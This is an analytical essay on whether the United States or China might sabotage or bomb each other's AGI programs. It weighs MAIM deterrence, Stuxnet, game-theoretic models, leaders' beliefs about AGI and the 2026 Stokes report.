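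David Abecassis, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), thinks that waiting for fully automated AI research would leave too little time to respond. The institute is a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Abecassis notes that AI takes over research work gradually, so there may be no obvious day on which a project crosses the threshold for a response. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it after training. Foreign spies would usually know less than the developers.

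Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept them. Abecassis objects that this is circular. A government can't convincingly threaten to sabotage dangerous projects until it can identify them, and it can't identify them without the inspections that the threat is supposed to secure. It could instead make a threat unrelated to dangerous AI, but the other side would have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail. Jason Ross Arnold argues more broadly in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would be less able to observe one another's progress than MAIM requires.

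Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has seemed eager to test that threshold. A vague threat can make the other side cautious, but the government that made it still won't know when to carry it out. If it guesses wrong, it could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

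### Whether the threat would stop a determined rival

In a March 2025 RAND commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. A government would lose its AI program whether it gave the program up or a rival destroyed it, so it might as well keep going and hope to escape sabotage.

A simple calculation shows when that reasoning holds. Let V be what the government would gain by completing its program, m the chance that sabotage stops it, and C the additional harm it suffers if sabotage succeeds, including wasted investment. If giving up is worth 0, continuing is worth (1 − m)V − mC. The threat therefore deters only if

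C > V × (1 − m) / m

If sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, C must be more than a quarter of V. If it works half the time, C must be greater than V. A government that expects superintelligence to make it dominant for generations would probably value that dominance at far more than four times the cost of its data centres. The saboteur would therefore have to be almost certain of success or threaten much more than the AI program.

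Abecassis similarly thinks sabotage would probably delay a program without stopping it, because developers can return to a saved version of a model, repair equipment or move their work elsewhere. To deter a determined state, the attacker would have to threaten wider punishment, which would increase the risk of war. Mazarr notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the RAND commentary also expressed doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

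Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. Such a state would have to spend money on protection, might choose safer methods and would reveal how aggressive it was by ignoring repeated warnings. That is plausible, but weaker than the original claim that threats of sabotage would keep states from trying for dominance. It also implies that sabotage would happen more often, because a government whose threats fail has to carry them out or lose credibility.

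Sabotage also risks escalation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack, so China could not assume a cyberattack would be safe. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides would stay ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence, which the RAND commentary called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

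Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that states would be tempted to attack one another's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They are right about the temptation, but some of their proposals would add to it. A government that avoided hardening its data centres would raise s, the chance that an attack succeeds, for every country that might attack them.

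Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and that they protect those programs in case the promises fail. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that neither country faces a moment when it must attack or be dominated. If AI research speeds up as sharply as Hendrycks expects, Mazarr's argument offers little reassurance.

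### What Stuxnet achieved

The best-known sabotage of a weapons program is Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges break down at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Most experts believe the United States and Israel created it, though neither government has admitted it.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. That is about 11 per cent, the figure MIRI uses. IAEA inspectors reported that the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to about 3,800 in early 2010, but was back to about 4,800 by November. Iran's centrifuges often broke down on their own, so Stuxnet may not explain the whole drop.

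Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing throughout this period. Officials in the Obama administration told the *New York Times* in 2012 that the sabotage had delayed the program by 18 months to two years, but other experts doubted that estimate. By late 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, so Stuxnet did not achieve durable success.

The attackers suffered little in return. Iran did not respond with military force, even after President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that malicious software had caused problems with a limited number of centrifuges. But it built up its own hacking forces. Starting in late 2011, hackers working for Iran repeatedly knocked American banks' websites offline, costing the banks tens of millions of dollars. A National Security Agency document that Edward Snowden leaked describes those attacks as retaliation for Western action against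 Iran's nuclear program.

Later sabotage had a worse result. In April 2021 an explosion cut power at Natanz, and Iran blamed Israel. Within a week Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, much closer to weapons grade than its previous 20 per cent. President Hassan Rouhani presented this as a response to the attack. Iran may already have been looking for a reason to do this, as it was also negotiating over American sanctions. But sabotage that makes the victim speed up its program could raise the strike condition's q, the chance that the program brings the feared loss.

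The Iranian case suggests that sabotage is much less dangerous for the attacker than bombing and also achieves much less. However, Iran had few good ways to punish the United States, whereas China and the United States have more ways to punish each other. An 18-month delay, which did not stop Iran's nuclear program, could also decide a race to AGI if the leader were only a year ahead.

### Attacks small enough to hide

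Mueller thinks the victim's response will depend largely on how extreme the attack is and how easily the victim can identify the attacker. A nuclear arsenal may strongly deter a missile attack on data centres. But the threat of nuclear retaliation is not believable below some level of damage, and neither side knows exactly where that level is. An attacker can stay safely below it by keeping the attack small and deniable, but an attack that is easy to hide will probably do less harm to the program.

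So sabotage reduces r and K, the direct cost, but usually reduces s too. The table uses invented values, with q at 0.2 and D, the damage from major retaliation, at 500. The bombing column repeats the earlier worked example.

| | Bombing | Large cyberattack | Small, deniable sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, chance of durable success | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| K, direct cost | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| r, chance of major retaliation | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
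| Expected cost | 155 | 11 | 0.45 |
| Expected loss averted if L is 100 | 6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| L needed to break even | 2,583 | 367 | 75 |

Small sabotage is only a tenth as likely as bombing to succeed, but its expected cost is less than 1/300 of bombing's. It is worthwhile even if L, the feared loss, is 100, as in the original worked case, so a leader would not need to think that AGI could bring world domination. The large cyberattack is worthwhile only at a higher L, but one still smaller than the damage from nuclear retaliation.

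With these numbers, sabotage also makes bombing less attractive by giving the leader a better option. Small sabotage has the highest net benefit until L reaches about 440, and the large cyberattack has the highest from there until L reaches 4,800. Without either option, a leader would start to favour bombing when L reached 2,583.

This assumes that the leader chooses only once. If sabotage fails, bombing becomes worthwhile at 2,583 again, and the rival is closer to finishing. Israel bombed Natanz fifteen years after the discovery of Stuxnet, so sabotage can delay bombing without removing the reasons for it.

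Leaders could also misjudge r. A victim might trace an attack that the attacker thought was untraceable, or blame the wrong country. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has less hope of competing. If a major American project failed for unclear reasons, officials might suspect China when the cause was Russian sabotage or an ordinary fault.

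Defence, punishment and reassurance, Mueller's three ways of preventing such attacks, all have drawbacks. A country pays for defence in advance, whether or not anyone would have attacked, and strict security can slow its own AI research. An attacker can also look for whatever the defender left unprotected. Even a very low s may not deter a low-cost attack. If an attack cost only 0.01 and carried no risk of retaliation, a success rate of 0.001 would be enough to justify it, because the expected gain (0.001 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.02) would exceed the cost.

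Threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter an attack, because a country that is losing the race might be willing to give up its own AI program to stop the leader's. A harsher threat is harder to believe. If the defender announces exactly what would trigger retaliation, the attacker learns what it can do without provoking it.

Sharing technology to reassure a rival could make the rival better at attacking. A country also can't both fully protect its data centres and leave them exposed to reassure rivals. Mueller recommends measures that don't conflict with other measures, such as getting better at tracing attacks and removing weak points whose loss would cripple the whole program.

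### When both sides use sabotage

The calculations so far include sabotage by only one country, but a victim that will not risk war over a damaged data centre might well sabotage the attacker in return.

Sabotage helps the country that is behind only if that country does more damage than it receives. Suppose that the leader is 18 months from AGI and its rival is 24 months away. If the rival's sabotage slows the leader by a quarter, the leader will also need 24 months. If the leader then slows the rival by a quarter, the rival will need 32 months, and the leader's advantage will have grown from six months to eight.

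*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the choice facing the United States and China. Its simplest model is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated. In this model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage.

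An example with invented payoffs shows how this happens. Each country gets 3 if neither uses sabotage and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Whatever the other country does, each gets 1 more by using sabotage, so both use it and get 2 instead of 3. But if the risk of escalation lowered every saboteur's expected payoff by more than 1, both would do better to refrain. The result therefore depends on the assumption that sabotage does little harm to the saboteur.

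Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation possible, because a player who cheats can expect to be punished in later rounds. Suppose both countries refrain from sabotage until one cheats, after which both use it permanently. The cheater gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round, so restraint lasts only if the chance of another round is at least one half. Each country must also know when the other has cheated, which is difficult when sabotage is deniable.

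Root finds that repetition makes competition between the United States and China worse, as do the prospect of "wonder weapons" from AGI and the possibility of a first strike. This may be partly because both countries have less reason to worry about later rounds when one might soon win the race. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model when the two countries also face growing shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or loss of control. In Tan's model, where holding back could not protect a country from its rival's failure, the threat of shared catastrophe did not slow the race. Fear of disaster may therefore encourage restraint only if a country can reduce the danger by holding back.

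Simulation exercises give some idea of how people make these choices. Abecassis reports that in the exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both AI programs but never stopped them. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a similar exercise in which teams play governments and AI companies. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force against the leader, as in the war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, though here too the players faced no real retaliation.

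## What leaders in Washington and Beijing appear to believe about AGI

The danger that sceptics describe exists only if leaders come to fear a rival's AGI more than almost anything else. Outsiders can judge whether they do only from what leaders say, what they spend and which policies they choose. Speeches are weak evidence, since a president who promises to win the AI race may be thinking mainly about jobs or share prices. Policies that require a government to give something up are more informative.

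A leader who ordered a strike on a nuclear-armed rival's AI program would probably have to hold three beliefs.

| Belief | Effect on the strike condition | What a leader without this belief might do |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | Raises q, the chance that the rival's program brings the feared loss | Wait for better evidence |
| The first country to reach AGI wins lastingly | Raises L, the feared loss | Let the rival go first, then catch up |
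| An attack can stop the rival without a ruinous war | Raises s, the chance of durable success, and lowers r, the chance of major retaliation | Race, negotiate or prepare to live with the rival's AGI |

### Washington

Many people in Washington have come to think that AGI is near and that the first country to build it will win. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, key members of the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. People in policy circles began to argue that it would arrive suddenly and give whoever built it first lasting dominance. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said in March 2025 that he expected something like AGI within a few years, quite likely during Trump's second term.

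The boldest official document is the 2024 annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress but has no power to make policy. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The report gave little evidence that China was running a similar program. People who want to spend heavily on winning a race presumably think they can win it without a preventive strike on their rival.

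Some members of Congress also expected AGI soon. Vandenbroeck notes that Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing in September 2024 that the latest predictions put AGI one to three years away. Senator Mike Rounds proposed a Pentagon steering committee on AGI in July 2025, and Congress included a version in the defence law it passed that December. A committee costs very little, though, so a legislator might support one without thinking AGI likely.

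President Trump has talked more about winning the AI race than about AGI. In January 2025 he made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and that July his administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. In November 2025 he compared the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in scientific research, to the Manhattan Project. But not all of his advisers expected the race to have a definite end. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had proved wrong, because the leading models were performing at similar levels. He measured success largely by how much of the world used American technology.

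Trump's decisions about chips also suggest that he did not then see AGI as a matter of national survival. In December 2025 he allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. Supporters of such sales argued that they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. A president who expected AGI to decide within a few years which country dominated the other would be very unlikely to have risked selling China these chips.

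But Washington has also restricted China's access to chips since October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Shortly before the controls began, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Chinese companies later got around the controls by using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration began requiring licences in November 2026 for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. Officials can favour such controls without expecting AGI, for instance because they want to slow China's weapons programs.

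Chip controls give a frightened president something to try before using force. In the worked example of bombing a nuclear-armed rival, L had to reach 2,583 to justify the attack. Controls that halved q from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise that threshold to about 5,167.

The American oil embargo of 1941 helped convince Japan's leaders that they would only get weaker if they waited. A Chinese leader who thought AGI would decide everything might see American chip controls in much the same way. China's position is much less desperate than Japan's was, though, because it makes its own AI chips and its best laboratories are only months behind the American ones.

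Role-playing exercises suggest which belief would matter most in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants played advisers to the American government during an AI emergency. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive responses. An aggressive response need not be a military strike, and there is little public evidence that any senior American official thinks the United States could safely bomb China's AI program.

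### Beijing

Chinese leaders' statements about AGI are hard to interpret because the usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, used the term when it called for attention to both developing the technology and preventing risks. This might have been an early sign of interest in AGI, or just a response to ChatGPT.

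Beijing's best-known AI policy, AI Plus, focuses on using the technology. The government set it out in August 2025, with the aim that new AI devices, agents and similar applications reach an adoption rate of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), based on a forum in the US Capitol, describes China as giving more weight to spreading AI through industry and American companies as giving more to breakthroughs at the frontier.

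Private investment in Chinese AI looks modest for a country that believes its survival is at stake, but it leaves out much of what the Chinese state and large Chinese companies spend. Private investors put about $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024 and about $9 billion in China, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Alibaba alone promised in February 2025 to spend about $53 billion on computing over three years.

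In September 2025 Chinese regulators also told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, apparently to help Chinese chipmakers. That decision makes sense if Beijing expects decades of competition, whereas a government that expected AGI within two years would have wanted every chip it could get.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious about AGI than their government. DeepSeek has named AGI as its goal since its founding in 2023, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, CNAS China specialist Jacob Stokes concludes that the truth about China's policy is a messy mix of several interpretations. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority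 for Beijing but is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

Chinese military scholars take AGI seriously. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University wrote about its effects on war in the armed forces' newspaper, in an article translated as *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. Hu held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the Chinese military's first large computer war-gaming system. AGI is clearly a respectable subject among people who train China's senior commanders, although a newspaper article by two professors is not military doctrine.

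There is less evidence that Chinese leaders expect the first country to reach AGI to gain a lasting advantage. They do worry about being excluded. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation. Scholars at CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, write that no major power wants to fall behind, but also argue that AI safety belongs on the agenda of high-level talks with the United States.

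Karl Mueller's suggestion that Beijing might let the Americans reach AGI first and then make better use of it fits this evidence fairly well. DeepSeek released a reasoning model in January 2025, only four months after OpenAI showed its first. But this strategy depends on China staying close behind, which becomes harder if American companies keep their best models to themselves. A Chinese leader who stopped believing that China could keep up would have much more reason to consider sabotage or force.

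Beijing also has a peaceful way to put pressure on Washington. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons, including stricter review of exports for advanced chips. It suspended the new controls for a year after Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met a few weeks later. China's leaders were evidently willing to exchange this leverage for relief from American trade measures.

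Public evidence about Beijing's views could be badly misleading, because a government that wanted to build AGI in secret would have reason to talk publicly about using AI in factories and phones instead. The United States hid the original Manhattan Project so well that Harry Truman learned what it was for only after he became president.

### The Stokes report and the headlines

In a report published on 27 August 2026, Stokes asks how the United States and China would compete if AGI already existed or were imminent. He does not predict that AGI will arrive.

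He recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, which is the closest any of his nine main recommendations comes to bombing China. He also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, finding better ways to track progress towards AGI, and opening diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China.

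Stokes discusses force as an option, alongside diplomacy, espionage and cyberattacks. He thinks that if China seemed close to AGI or had already achieved it, the United States should consider striking the data centres used to train and run the system. American agencies would have to work out which buildings to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the danger of a general war. Stokes calls this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French account of the report. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

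Stokes said at an online event on 3 September that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. His recommendation goes further than an exercise but is still advice about planning.

The headlines were less careful. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, did keep the word "consider", though he wrote that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable. A week later, the headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented a contingency as an instruction. Both headlines identified Stokes by his work in the Obama administration, where he served on Vice President Biden's national security staff (USCC, *Jacob Stokes Bio*, 2024). Readers could easily have taken the proposal for something close to official thinking.

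CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) states that CNAS takes no institutional positions and that its publications give only their authors' views. This proposal is therefore not CNAS's position, let alone government policy. Governments also plan many attacks they never carry out, as the Joint Chiefs did against China in 1963.

Stokes's own views do not amount to a case for a strike. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and power more cheaply than it could by other means, which he thinks might sometimes be unworkable. He also warns that AGI's arrival might be neither sudden nor observable, which would make it hard for officials to know when to act. Earlier, in May 2026, Stokes and Remler (2026) urged Trump to talk to Xi about military AI.

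The idea of a strike was not new in Washington either. In a December commentary on AGI, CNAS (2025) described a debate with proposals ranging from a Manhattan Project to military preemption, and recommended starting from humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight in Washington, said that hitting Chinese data centres because of how China might use them in future "would be the height of recklessness". Guancha, a Chinese nationalist news site, picked up the criticism in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* ("'Extremely reckless': US think tank proposes attacking Chinese data centres", 2026). It described the think tank's report as an attempt to use an imagined technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure, and warned that this would push technological competition towards a hot war. The article was not a statement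 by the Chinese government.

Such reports could still influence Beijing. A Chinese official who thought Washington was choosing targets would have good reason to disperse, protect and hide China's data centres. That would lower s for an American attacker, but it would also make China's progress harder to see and American misjudgments more likely. The threat to data centres is real, since Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States.

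### Talks and resilience

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. After a second meeting, in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios.

The incident channel could help with one danger of sabotage. If a large American training run failed for no clear reason, officials in Washington could ask Beijing about it before retaliating, though they might not believe the answer. The channel would be less useful for finding out how close China was to AGI, since neither country is likely to reveal its progress.

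In November the two presidents talked about AI again, in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in November 2024, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

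The two presidents' meetings show that both think AI important enough to discuss in person, and that in 2026 they were still looking for ways to manage the competition. The meetings do not show that either president expects superintelligence, although a September Axios headline called the new talks a "super intelligence" dialogue. Presidents who feared only hackers, autonomous weapons or accidents would also want to talk. Rivals can negotiate while preparing to fight, as Japan and the United States did in 1941.

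Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout proposal would prepare the United States for the possibility that talks fail. They want Washington to avoid strategic disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Their plan is to make the American AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as those forces change.

The countermeasures might help keep the peace as much as the resilience would, by making Americans less afraid. A president who thought the country could survive China reaching AGI first would estimate a lower L and have less reason to attack. But Beijing might see American countermeasures as preparation for an attack. Rideout, like the Stokes report, is a proposal by researchers outside the government.

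### Whether AGI still sounds like science fiction

Rendall and colleagues expected policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they had no experience of it. Such a dismissal is harder to assume after 2026. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Even a president who understands neither proof can notice that AI has done what the best mathematicians could not.

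It would now be rash to assume that leaders in Washington or Beijing will dismiss AGI, although a leader could accept AI's mathematical proofs and still doubt that the same systems would soon run a factory or plan a military campaign. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check whether an answer is right.

Believing that AGI is near is not enough to make a strike worthwhile. Suppose a leader raises the chance that a rival will soon reach AGI from 50 to 90 per cent, but still sees only a 20 per cent chance that the rival would gain lasting dominance from it. q then rises from 0.1 to 0.18, and in the bombing case the break-even L falls from about 5,167 to about 2,870, still nearly six times the damage from nuclear retaliation. If the leader also raised the chance of lasting dominance to 60 per cent, q would be 0.54 and the break-even L would fall to about 957.

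The events of 2026 provide mixed evidence about whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic separately disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard some problems are for computers. Two companies that reach the same major result in the same month are close in capability. However, both are American, and the relevant gap is between the United States and China.

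That distance could grow even if China stays the same number of months behind. The research group METR measures AI systems by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the systems can complete half the time. In March 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every seven months, and in November 2026 about every 3.6 months. With a six-month lead, a country's systems can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's can at the slower pace, and about 3.2 times as long at the faster pace. If progress keeps speeding up, Chinese leaders will find it harder to believe they can safely let the United States go first.
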